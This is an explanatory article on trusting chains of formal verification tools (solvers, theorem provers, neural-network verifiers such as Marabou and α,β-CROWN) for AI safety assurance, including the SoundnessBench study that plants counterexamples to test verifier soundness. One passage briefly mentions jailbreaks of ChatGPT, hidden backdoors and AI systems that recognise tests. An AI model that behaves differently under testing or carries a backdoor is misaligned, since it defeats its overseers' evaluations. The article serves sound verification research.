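# Trusting chains of different verification tools in AI assurance

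## What a chain of verification tools is and where trust enters it

Formal verification means proving mathematically, in a language that a computer can check, that a program, circuit or other engineered system has a stated property. The precise statement of that property is the specification. Testing covers only the cases that somebody thought to try. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) explains that formal verification, by contrast, guarantees that an implementation meets its full specification.

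A safety argument for an AI system usually needs more than one kind of proof, and no single tool is good at all of them. Tools that verify neural networks typically can't express the laws of motion, while tools that can express any mathematics may be too slow to use on a network with a million weights. Engineers therefore pass results from one tool to the next, and the final claim depends on every tool in the chain and every hand-over between them.

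### Four tools, with a small question for each

A SAT solver decides whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a formula. Given the three conditions "a or b", "not a, or b" and "not b", it reports that no choice satisfies all of them. Industrial formulas have the same form and can contain millions of variables.

An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain numbers, arrays and functions. For example, 2x = 2y + 1 has no solution if x and y are declared as whole numbers, because the left side is even and the right side is odd. If they are declared as real numbers, it has solutions, such as x = 0.5 and y = 0. The formula looks the same in both cases, so a mistake about the variables' types when one tool passes it to another can change the problem without any visible change to the formula.

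A theorem prover, such as Lean or Rocq, can be used to prove claims that cover too many cases to check one by one, such as the claim that the sum of two even numbers is always even. A person or an AI model writes the proof (here, 2m + 2n = 2(m + n)), and a small program inside the prover, called the kernel, checks every step.

A neural-network verifier tries to prove a property of a network's outputs for every input in some region. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, state the problem in one line:

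for all x in C, h(x) > 0

Here C is the region of inputs, and h runs the network on x and converts its outputs into a single score that is positive when the behaviour is acceptable. For an image classifier, C is often a small box around one image, containing every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some ε. The score is then the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class. If h is positive throughout the box, no change that small can make the network pick a different class.

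A toy network with two neurons shows how such a proof can go. Let h(x) = 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x), and let C run from −0.6 to 0.6. This function equals 1 − |x|, which never drops below 0.4 on C, so the property holds. A common verification method bounds each neuron separately. Each lies between 0 and 0.6, so the method shows only that h is at least 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is too low to prove the property. The verifier then splits the region at zero. On the right half the second neuron is always 0, so h is at least 0.4, and the left half works the same way. Real verifiers also combine bounding and splitting. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the verifier β-CROWN as a combination of bound propagation and branch-and-bound search. The drawback of splitting is that the number of pieces can double with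 every neuron that needs a split.

A verifier that stopped after the first, crude bound and returned "unknown" would still be sound. Soundness means that whenever the tool reports that a property holds, the property does hold, so C contains no counterexample, meaning no input with h(x) ≤ 0. Completeness means that the tool, given enough time, settles every question it accepts. Soundness matters far more for safety, because an unsound tool can pass a dangerous system, while an incomplete one wastes effort. Even when the theory guarantees soundness, bugs in the implementation can undo it, as Zhou and colleagues note.

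### Why "no violation exists" is the harder answer to trust

When the verifier reports a violation, it returns an input as a counterexample. Anyone can check it by running the network once on that input and seeing whether the score is negative, so nobody has to trust the verifier or even know how it works.

Now suppose the tool reports that no violation exists. There is then no counterexample to run, and the claim covers more inputs than anyone could test. The tool gives the same one-word answer whether it worked correctly or skipped half the region because of a bug. A separate search for counterexamples helps only if it finds one. If it finds none, the property may hold, or the search may have been weak.

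The organisers of VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural-network verifiers, check soundness mainly by comparing the tools' answers with one another. Zhou and colleagues recount that in 2023 the team behind the verifier Marabou reported 100% verification on a set of image-recognition networks. No participant could produce a counterexample for these networks, so the comparison could not expose an error. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems in the way Marabou used an external solver, which means the fault was in the connection between two tools.

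The remedy is to have the solver or verifier produce a certificate, a file that records the steps behind its answer so that another program can check them. For the three conditions above, the certificate needs two lines. The first derives b from "a or b" and "not a, or b", since together they force b to be true whatever a is. The second derives a contradiction from b and "not b". For the toy network, the certificate would record the split at zero and the bound on each half. The program that reads the file, called a proof checker, only confirms that each line follows from earlier ones. Because it doesn't have to search for a proof, it can be much smaller than the tool that produced the certificate.

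In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research programme, Ammann extends the idea to physical systems. AI does the demanding search for a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence implies the wanted property, and a small trusted checker validates it. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as a system moves, which shows that the system settles down. However, certificate formats differ between kinds of solver, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the proof-producing network verifiers work only with a specific base verifier.

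The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the verdict to be correct. A certificate replaces the solver in the trusted base with the checker, but the checker's compiler, the hardware and the specification remain. Engineers can remove other parts too. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof about a complete compiled program running as a Linux process. Since the proof concerns the machine code itself, a compiler bug can no longer invalidate it. However, the proof depends on a mathematical model of the x86 instruction set, which Leip calls notably harder to model than the simpler RISC-V.

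### From a requirement to an assurance case

A typical chain runs like this:

requirement → specification → translation → solver → theorem prover → assurance case

In an invented example, a small neural network controls a car's emergency brake. The requirement is that the car must not hit a stationary obstacle ahead. An engineer turns this into a specification that the network commands full braking whenever the obstacle is closer than twice the stopping distance. A translation step converts the specification into the input format of a neural-network verifier, the solver in this chain, which proves it for all speeds and distances in a stated range. A theorem prover then takes the verifier's result as an assumption and proves that a car which brakes this way stops in time, given a model of the brakes and the road. The final part of the chain is the assurance case, the structured argument that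 the whole system is acceptable for its stated use. Some teams now manage assurance cases with software.

The specification can be wrong even when every later step is right. This one doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road. The essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* explains that a proof gives assurance that the implementation matches the specification, but not that the specification matches the world. Even a good specification fails if the inputs are false. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), on AI for physical machines, notes that a verified program can still act unsafely when the observed state is wrong, as when a sensor reports 40 metres and the true distance is 20. Using a language model to formalise the specification adds another risk. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translation from ordinary language into formal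 specifications mostly gets the syntax right but often gets the meaning wrong.

Translation is the least visible link. The network in the car takes numbers scaled between 0 and 1, while the requirement is stated in terms of metres and collisions. This difference is called the embedding gap. If whoever writes the conversion confuses kilometres per hour with metres per second, the verifier will prove a true statement about the wrong range of speeds. The verifier's verdict must also be translated into an assumption in the theorem prover. The claim that these two statements mean the same thing is called the correspondence between them, and often neither tool checks it. Zheng and colleagues argue that every such transformation must come with evidence of what it preserves, since an error can satisfy the syntax of an interface and still invalidate all the reasoning that depends on it. They recommend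 translation validation, which checks each output against its source instead of proving a complicated translator correct once and for all.

The danger with the solver is that it may wrongly report "verified". The theorem prover's kernel may also have a bug, but a more likely problem is that someone gives it a false assumption, because the kernel checks what follows from an assumption, not whether the assumption is true. In the brake example, the verifier's verdict is an assumption that the kernel doesn't check.

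The assurance case can fail by citing a valid proof about the wrong network. If the manufacturer retrains the network after verification, the network in the car is no longer the one that was verified. For formal evidence, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) requires sound proofs, a verified model that matches the implemented system, and qualified tools. Qualification is the process by which a regulator accepts a tool's output without checking it separately. Ammann raises the same worry about mismatch for proofs passed between organisations, where the recipient needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system being offered.

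### How the chances of error add up

A simple bound governs such a chain. Let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be the chances that each link is wrong in this particular use. If all the links are right, the conclusion is right. So a wrong conclusion requires at least one wrong link, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances:

P(wrong conclusion) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

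This is Boole's inequality, or the union bound, and it holds even if the links do not fail independently. The figures below are illustrative. The right-hand column shows the same chain after the solver starts writing certificates that a small checker verifies.

| Link | Chance of error | With a certificate and checker |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 3% | 3% |
| Translation | 1% | 1% |
| Solver | 0.5% | 0.01% |
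| Theorem prover | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Argument in the assurance case | 2% | 2% |
| Upper bound for the chain | 6.51% | 6.02% |

If the links failed independently, the chance of at least one error in the middle column would be about 6.4%, so the bound is close to the exact figure here. The certificate makes the solver's link fifty times safer but lowers the total by only half a percentage point, while halving the chance of a bad specification would lower it by one and a half. These numbers are invented, but practitioners describe the same shift. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling, and Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and the assumptions around them.

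The sum covers only the listed links, so it leaves out any unstated assumption, however likely that assumption is to be false. It's also hard to see how anyone would get reliable values for most of these probabilities, such as how often competent engineers write the wrong specification. The bound is more useful for deciding where to focus effort than for producing a figure to certify that a system is safe.

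Redundancy can make failure less likely. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard calculation from fault trees, a safety engineering technique. If two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and they fail independently, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Two verifiers that each err one time in a hundred would then agree on a false verdict at most one time in ten thousand. This bound depends on independence. If both verifiers read the same mistranslated file, they go wrong together, which is called a common-mode failure, and the second verifier adds no protection against that mistake.

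### Guaranteed safe AI, and how far proofs reach in 2026

The wish to build such chains around AI appears in a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which proposes a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI, with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be weaker than the name suggests. It may be a full proof, a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation, or, if neither is available, an estimate of such a limit that converges as computation increases.

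The paper argues against relying on tests because they can miss a serious failure without anyone noticing. It gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before users got around its safety precautions within a day of release. A developer could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. Any empirical result also assumes that deployment will resemble the test, and a system that recognises tests breaks that assumption. However, the other two components are difficult too. The paper concedes that neither "harm" nor "causation" is easy to formalise in general, and a proof based on a poor world model gives little assurance. RESI, a research institute for AI that is safe by design, agrees that testing cannot establish the absence of important classes of problem. It considers whether guarantees still hold when components are combined into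 larger systems to be an open research question.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded the idea through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that started in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and ends in 2027. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had dropped a planned machine-learning research team because general models were improving so fast that many of the needed abilities would soon arrive anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for modelling and proof instead. The programme had also hoped to show that society could deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann, who has since taken over as director, now considers timely international agreement on that less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might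 not become openly available. The programme's applications have moved to cybersecurity, for which ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists a rolling call for proposals. The programme has kept its toolkit of specifications, certificates and checkers, but its ambition to put all powerful AI behind that toolkit has faded.

Full proofs do exist for code, even at large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the work, the proofs fill about 180 million lines of Rocq and show that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the programs crash. The specifications came from existing automated tests,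 so the proofs cover the properties those tests were written to check.

Full proofs also exist for small neural networks. Zheng and colleagues judge that current verifiers can handle realistic networks of the size needed for control and perception tasks, including one for emergency braking. Applying the same methods directly to large foundation models raises severe problems of scale. It also raises severe problems of specification, because nobody has a formula for a property like "gives good advice".

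Evidence about how large language models behave comes mostly from tests. However, the abstract of *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 PLDI keynote, disputes that formal methods scale too poorly for such models and announces frameworks that certify properties such as secure code generation. It promises stronger "generalization guarantees" than benchmarks and red-teaming provide, though that term usually means a bound that carries over from sampled cases to unsampled ones, which is weaker than a proof for every input. For agents built on language models, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that only runtime monitoring, which checks actions as the agent takes them, has demonstrated use in production, and that its guarantees extend one or a few steps ahead. Zheng and colleagues would leave the large model outside the trusted base and prove properties of the interfaces, monitors and fallback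 controllers around it, where an engineer can write down what "correct" means.

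## A steering proof that joins a neural-network verifier to a theorem prover

A car drives along a straight road while a crosswind pushes it sideways. A neural network steers, using a slightly inaccurate sensor. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) proved that in a simple model this car never leaves the road, however long it drives. The proof needed both Marabou, a neural-network verifier, and Agda, a theorem prover, connected by a program also called Vehicle. Marabou can bound the network's output but cannot express a drive of unlimited length. Agda handles unlimited length with ordinary induction, but most theorem provers use excessive memory on even very small networks. Recent proofs in Coq (now Rocq) had covered networks of 10 or 20 nodes, while this network has more than 20,000.

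### The car and the property its network needs

The road is 6 metres wide, so the car is on it as long as it is at most 3 metres from the centre line. Time passes in steps. Position, velocity and wind all refer to the sideways direction, and at each step they change as follows:

- new wind = wind + shift
- new position = position + velocity + new wind
- new reading = new position + sensor error
- new velocity = velocity + N(new reading, old reading)

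The network N takes the last two sensor readings and outputs a change in velocity. The car starts on the centre line with all values at zero. The theorem assumes that the wind shifts by at most 1 per step and that the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. The wind itself can still grow without bound, and so can the car's sideways velocity, which the paper acknowledges is a simplification.

The proof requires one property of the network. Whenever the current reading x and the previous reading y both lie between −3.25 and 3.25,

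−1.25 < N(x, y) + 2x − y < 1.25

The expression 2x − y is a guess at the next position if the car keeps drifting as before: readings of 1 and then 2 suggest 3. Adding the network's correction gives the predicted position after steering, and the property keeps this prediction within 1.25 metres of the centre line. Substituting the model's equations into one another shows how far off the prediction can be:

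next position = (N(x, y) + 2x − y) − 2 × (current error) + (previous error) + (wind shift)

The four terms on the right are at most 1.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 1 in size, which add up to 3, the distance to the edge of the road. The Agda proof uses this bound in an induction over the list of wind shifts and sensor errors. At every step, if the last two positions were on the road, both readings were within 3.25, so the property applies and the next position is on the road too.

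A network isn't necessary here, because the formula N(x, y) = y − 2x makes the middle expression exactly zero and easily satisfies the property. Daggitt and colleagues concede that the problem is hardly challenging and that the size of the network is "complete overkill". A realistic controller would also have to steer through waypoints or around obstacles. The example is evidence that the connection between the tools works with a large network, but it is only weak evidence of how hard a property the tools can handle.

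### The part Marabou proves

Marabou searches for a counterexample. The property can fail in two ways, so Vehicle writes two queries. Both restrict x and y to between −3.25 and 3.25. One adds the condition that N(x, y) + 2x − y is at most −1.25, and the other that it is at least 1.25. Marabou showed in about 20 seconds on a mid-range laptop that neither query has a solution, so the property holds.

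A small error in writing these queries could make the verdict worthless. If the range were written as 3.25 ≤ x ≤ −3.25, no number would satisfy it, so Marabou would correctly report that the query had no solution, whatever the network did. The 2022 paper prints the bounds in this order in its listings of the intermediate steps, though the final queries have them in the correct order.

### Metres and network units

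The 2022 network took its readings in metres. In the version that Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, describe, the readings are first rescaled from the range −4 to 4 into the range 0 to 1, because networks perform best on inputs of that kind. A reading of r metres becomes (r + 4)/8, so 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625 and −3.25 becomes 0.09375. With a and b for the rescaled current and previous readings, the property turns into

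2.75 < N(a, b) + 16a − 8b < 5.25

for a and b between 0.09375 and 0.90625. It's hard to see a road in that.

Now suppose an engineer copies the metre version unchanged and verifies −1.25 < N(a, b) + 2a − b < 1.25. Two invented one-line controllers show the effect of this mistake. The first computes y − 2x from readings in metres. The second computes b − 2a from rescaled readings, so it satisfies the copied property for every input. Let the sensor be exact and the wind grow by 1 at each step.

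| Step | Wind | Position with y − 2x (metres) | Position with b − 2a (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3.56 |

The second controller is off the road at the third step, yet a verifier would have approved it.

In 2025 Daggitt and colleagues split the whole argument into three statements:

1. Any controller that has the property in metres keeps the car on the road.
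2. Any network that has the property in network units also has it in metres, once the rescaling is included.
3. This particular network has the property in network units.

Agda is well suited to the first statement and Marabou to the third, but neither suits the second. Verifiers aren't built to reason about arbitrary conversion code, and in a theorem prover somebody would have to write out the network-unit property by hand, which for an image network can involve tens of thousands of inputs. This step has to cross the embedding gap and, according to the paper, lacked a practical method. The paper describes the usual practice as writing the specification separately for the training tool, the verifier and the theorem prover, and judging informally that all the versions mean the same.

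### One specification compiled three ways

With Vehicle, the user writes the property once, in metres, and includes the rescaling formula in the same file. A compiler does the rest.

For training, it produces a loss function, which measures how badly the network violates the property. Training tries to reduce this loss. In one common scheme, a value of 1.5 gives a loss of 0.25 when the limit is 1.25. Training this way doesn't guarantee that the finished network has the property, so the network still has to be verified.

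For Marabou, the compiler negates the property, splits it into queries and uses algebra to eliminate the quantities in metres. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it from network units back into two sensor readings in metres and shows them to the user.

For Agda, it produces a file that declares the network as a function and states the property in the original units. Agda users can then import this file into their proof about the car.

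Vehicle's type checker tracks the dimensions of every array, so it reports an error if a specification gives a two-input network three inputs or reads the third element of a two-element list. The 2022 version also checks the declared type of the network against the actual network file. Marabou accepts only linear constraints and can't handle a mixture of "for all" and "there exists", so the compiler rejects specifications that break either restriction and shows the user where the problem arose. This is useful because some example specifications run to more than 300 lines.

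The type checker does not catch unit errors, because a position in metres and a rescaled position are both real numbers. If the specification rescales with (r + 4)/8 while the software in the car uses (r + 5)/10, every check still passes. Every check also passes if the current and previous readings are swapped, since both are entries in the same list. Vehicle removes the need to translate between tools by hand, but an engineer still has to confirm that the rescaling in the specification matches the one in the car.

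### What the Agda proof leaves unchecked

The generated Agda file declares the network as a postulate, a function that Agda accepts without a definition. A macro takes the place of the proof of the network's property. It calls Vehicle, which looks up the stored result and reports whether Marabou verified the property. Agda's kernel never processes the network's weights or any of Marabou's reasoning.

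A wrong verdict from Marabou would therefore go unnoticed, and the theorem wouldn't apply to the network in the car. The theorem would still be true of every function that has the property. Such functions exist (y − 2x is one), so the error wouldn't make Agda's logic contradictory. Marabou can produce certificates, but in 2026 the Vehicle team still listed checking them inside the theorem prover as future work.

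Vehicle stores Marabou's result with a hash of the network file. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes. If someone retrains the network and overwrites the file, the hashes no longer match and the Agda proof fails the next time anyone checks it. Storing the result also saves time, because users often recheck an Agda file several times a minute and can't wait for Marabou each time. However, the hash covers the file on the developer's disk and doesn't show which file the manufacturer installed in the car.

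In 2022 Daggitt and colleagues also pointed out that someone could edit the generated Agda file, say by changing 1.25 to 1, and so claim a stronger property than the one Marabou verified. Vehicle recorded a hash of that file too, but an Agda macro couldn't get the location of its own source file, so Vehicle couldn't check the file against the hash.

The translation is also part of the trusted base. By 2025 the team had proved in Agda that compiling a specification to loss functions and verifier queries preserves its meaning, but they had not proved this for the output to theorem provers. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, give a written proof for the main step. The proof assumes that the underlying type checker and constraint solver are correct. They argue that a mismatch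 is unlikely because the Vehicle language is so small. That seems reasonable for the language, though each theorem prover also needs its own 700 to 1,000 lines of translation code. The whole approach also treats the network as a function on exact real numbers, although the actual network computes with rounding.

### Starting from a proof about the physics

With Vehicle, a person has to work out which property the network needs, including the figure of 1.25 in the steering proof. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) instead derives the property from an existing safety proof.

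Differential dynamic logic is a logic for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion. In it, [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every possible run of the program α, and α may contain differential equations. For a car that follows another car, the safety claim has the form

initial conditions → [(controller; motion)*] distance > 0

where the star means any number of repetitions. The controller in this formula isn't a network. It is an envelope, a loose description of all the actions that are safe in a given situation, such as braking at any time but accelerating only when the gap is large enough. Engineers prove the envelope safe in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, or take a proven one from the literature.

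A method called ModelPlex then turns the envelope into a formula that tests whether an action is allowed in a given state. This formula becomes the specification for the network. The verifier searches the proven safe region for a state where the network outputs a forbidden action. If a sound verifier shows that no such state exists, a theorem in the paper guarantees that the car is safe for unlimited time under the network's control.

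The resulting queries are harder than those in the steering example. Physical limits usually involve products and squares (braking distance grows with the square of speed), and common verifiers handle only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore built Mosaic, which approximates the nonlinear constraints with linear pieces, sends linear queries to an ordinary verifier, and uses an SMT solver to check whether each apparent counterexample is real. For aircraft collision avoidance, simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

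In that case study the networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and each has 270 neurons. The researchers used an existing envelope proof to test eight networks, one for each previous advisory, against an intruder in level flight. Two were safe, and the other six each had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one scenario the network advises a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute and then reverses to a descent, and six seconds later the aircraft come dangerously close. The two safe results exclude "clear of conflict" advisories, and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found failures for those two networks as well.

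Verification took hours for a 270-neuron network with realistic physics, but seconds for a 20,000-node network with an easy linear property. Teuber and colleagues criticise Vehicle for supporting only linear properties, which limits its use for physical systems. In 2026, Daggitt and colleagues objected in turn that the differential-logic work joins its two proofs with pen and paper, so no machine checks that they fit. Both objections are fair, and Teuber is also an author of the 2026 paper.

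A follow-up, *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), applies the logic to a network that drives a car straight along a highway. The paper's safety conditions hold for any choice of the model's parameters, and engineers can use them to verify the network in advance or to monitor its actions while it drives.

### Four theorem provers and a drug pump

By 2026 Vehicle could export to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra as well as Agda, and Daggitt and colleagues had proved the steering theorem in all four. Agda had proved poorly suited to physics because its standard library has no standard representation of real numbers. The Rocq and Imandra exports treat the verifier's result as an axiom, a statement accepted everywhere without proof. The Isabelle export treats it as an assumption attached to a named context, so every theorem that depends on it carries a visible condition.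 Only the Agda and Rocq versions are linked to Vehicle's stored results, so retraining the network would not trigger a warning in the Isabelle and Imandra proofs themselves.

Rocq's richer mathematics made a continuous example possible. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. The network's inputs are the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Marabou checks that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose stays within a limit. Rocq then uses a model of how the body absorbs and eliminates the drug to prove that the concentration never exceeds the limit after any number of doses. The guarantee covers only overdoses, so a network that gave almost no drug could also meet it.

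The published files for this example contain a small mismatch of a kind that matters in a chain of tools: the axioms exported to Rocq, as printed, don't imply the theorem's assumption. The theorem assumes the peak condition for every concentration up to the limit, which is 30 in the printed file. At exactly 30, that condition allows no dose. The axioms are slightly weaker. Between 29.7 and 30, they require only that the dose be below 0.001. A dose of 0.0005 would satisfy them and still push the concentration over the limit by about 0.00002. The 2026 paper explains that Marabou's limitations with strict inequalities forced changes to the specification, and the properties in its readable version are strong enough. The difference has no medical importance.

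### A common language for verifier queries

Vehicle first wrote its queries in Marabou's own format. Most verifiers in the VNN-COMP competition already used a shared format, VNN-LIB, but it was loosely defined. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), version 1.0 had no formal syntax, so solvers implemented incompatible variants. It also lacked types and a precise definition of what a query meant, so no one could prove a translation into VNN-LIB correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) had already criticized the format for limiting each query to one network. This limit rules out directly comparing an original network with a compressed copy.

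Version 2.0 fixes these faults. Each query declares its networks, with the number type and shape of every input and output, and a type checker compares the declarations with the network files. Roy and colleagues defined the meaning of queries mathematically and formalised the whole standard in Agda. Existing solvers calculate with exact real numbers, although networks run on rounded ones. In version 2.0, a user who wants to allow this must declare the inputs and outputs as "real", and so accept that the answer may be unsound for the network as it runs.

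A query still doesn't identify its network file, which the user supplies separately. The solver matches the query's declared inputs to the file's inputs by order, so swapping two inputs of the same type and shape raises no error. The meaning of a query also depends on the version of ONNX, the usual file format for networks. Roy and colleagues stress that a verification record needs both the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions, and note that people sometimes omit them.

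Adoption of VNN-LIB 2.0 has been quick. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that every benchmark in the main track had a 2.0 version. The tools could read most of these and fell back on version 1.0 when a benchmark used a construct they didn't support. The organisers want to drop the old version next year. Vehicle's developers are waiting for the standard to spread further. The Vehicle language can already express nonlinear properties, but Vehicle can't use the solvers that handle them, including the one Teuber and colleagues built, because those solvers don't yet read VNN-LIB 2.0.

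## Neural-network verifiers that passed networks with planted counterexamples

In the steering proof, Agda accepted Marabou's verdict without checking the network. It is difficult to test how far such verdicts deserve trust, because hard neural-network queries usually have no known answers to compare them with. The only programs able to answer these queries are the verifiers under test, so the organisers of VNN-COMP have to score the tools without ground truth.

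### Ten points for an answer nobody can refute

Under the scoring rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing for "unknown" or for running out of time. When two tools disagree, the one that reported a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. If no tool supplies a valid counterexample, "verified" counts as correct.

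Let q be the chance that a "verified" answer is false and that another tool also exposes it. The expected score for giving that answer is

10 × (1 − q) − 150 × q = 10 − 160q

which is positive whenever q is below 1/16. The penalty looks harsh, but on a benchmark where counterexamples are very hard to find, q stays small even for a badly broken verifier. The damage is also limited. A tool whose points on a benchmark are negative gets a score of zero for that benchmark, so any further wrong answers there are free.

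The benchmark on which Marabou reported 100% in 2023 was close to a worst case for catching an unsound verifier. It consisted of vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The team behind α,β-CROWN, a rival verifier that builds on β-CROWN, had proposed the benchmark and removed every image that a simple method could verify or for which an adversarial attack found a counterexample. Such an attack starts at a random point in the region and repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the score. The remaining questions were hard, but hardly any could expose an unsound tool, and the benchmark's description now includes a warning about this. In 2025, α,β-CROWN verified 125 of the benchmark's 200 questions, and the next best tool, PyRAT, verified 83. In hindsight, Marabou's 100% looks suspicious, but tools don't lose points for suspicious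 results.

### Training a network to be wrong at one point

SoundnessBench (Zhou et al., journal version 2025) supplies the missing ground truth by building networks with known counterexamples. The researchers generate a random input with a random label, then plant a counterexample nearby by shifting every coordinate up or down by 98% to 100% of the permitted ε. The planted point therefore sits near a corner of the box of allowed perturbations. For a network with 75 inputs, that box has 2⁷⁵ corners, about 4 × 10²².

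They then train the network on the sum of two losses. The first makes it misclassify the planted point and is, in essence,

max(0, score of correct class − score of wrong class + 0.01)

This loss term reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so it does not push the lead any wider. Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead makes the counterexample easier for attacks to find.

The second loss discourages misclassification everywhere else. In each round of training, the researchers attack the current network and penalise it for any input that the attack gets it to misclassify. The two losses conflict, and training at first failed to settle because fixing the network against the newest attack often made it misclassify older attack points again. The researchers therefore kept the attack points from the last 300 rounds and trained on all of them. In a comparison on four settings, training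 on only the newest attack produced no hidden counterexamples. Replacing the 0.01 rule with an ordinary classification loss produced at most 1.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.8 to 10 with the rule.

A planted point is useful only if a quick attack can't find it, since verifiers usually run one before they start the proof. The researchers attacked every network much harder than during training, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and also ran AutoAttack, a set of attack methods. They threw out every instance where any attack succeeded, which left 206 of the 260 planted points in 26 networks. The wrong regions around these points are tiny. In the two networks that the researchers measured, changing each input by less than a thousandth was, on average, enough to restore the correct answer. The benchmark also contains 260 ordinary instances without planted points, so that developers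 can't assume every property in it is false.

These networks are small and artificial, with at most 75 inputs and random data. That hardly matters for testing soundness, because a "verified" result is false if the network violates the property in even a tiny region of its inputs. Larger networks would make a worse test, because many verifiers would time out before their bugs appeared.

### Which verifiers passed them

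The researchers ran α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou, with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes, one that splits the problem on neuron states and one that splits the input region. Where the two modes' counts differ, the table gives the neuron-splitting count first.

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | False "verified", α,β-CROWN | False "verified", NeuralSAT | False "verified", Marabou 2023 |
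|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| The other 21 networks | 166 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper reports these results as percentages, which hide how small some groups are. One "100%" for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT is based on a single instance and another on nine. Over the whole benchmark, α,β-CROWN was wrong on at most 10 of 206 instances and the 2023 Marabou on 29. These errors are still serious, because there should be none and they cluster by type of network. A tool's good record on other designs is therefore little reassurance to someone who uses average pooling.

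No other verifier in the test found any counterexamples in the tanh networks or the vision transformers. Under the competition's rules, all 29 of Marabou's false verdicts would have earned full points.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false verdicts, but a tool that always returned "unknown" would also have given none. Neither tool verified any of the ordinary instances on the pooling networks, and neither supports the vision transformers.

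Zhou and colleagues deliberately added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to test how severe a bug must be before SoundnessBench exposes it. In one experiment, the modified verifiers discarded a random share of the new subproblems in each round of splitting. On the four small convolutional networks in this test, the first false verdict appeared only when that share reached 38% to 45%, so a verifier that skipped a third of its subproblems would have passed. A clean result on SoundnessBench is therefore fairly weak evidence that a verifier has no bugs, although a false verdict proves that it has one.

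### One library under two verifiers

The errors on the pooling networks came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the average of each window. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far the window moves each time. The library computed bounds as if the two were equal. They often are, but they weren't in these networks, so the library returned unsound bounds without reporting an error.

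An invented example shows how the assumption can affect whether a property holds. For the inputs 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 0 and a window of three, a stride of three gives averages of 1 and 2, while a stride of one gives 1, 2, 3 and 2. The property "no output exceeds 2" therefore holds with a stride of three but not with a stride of one.

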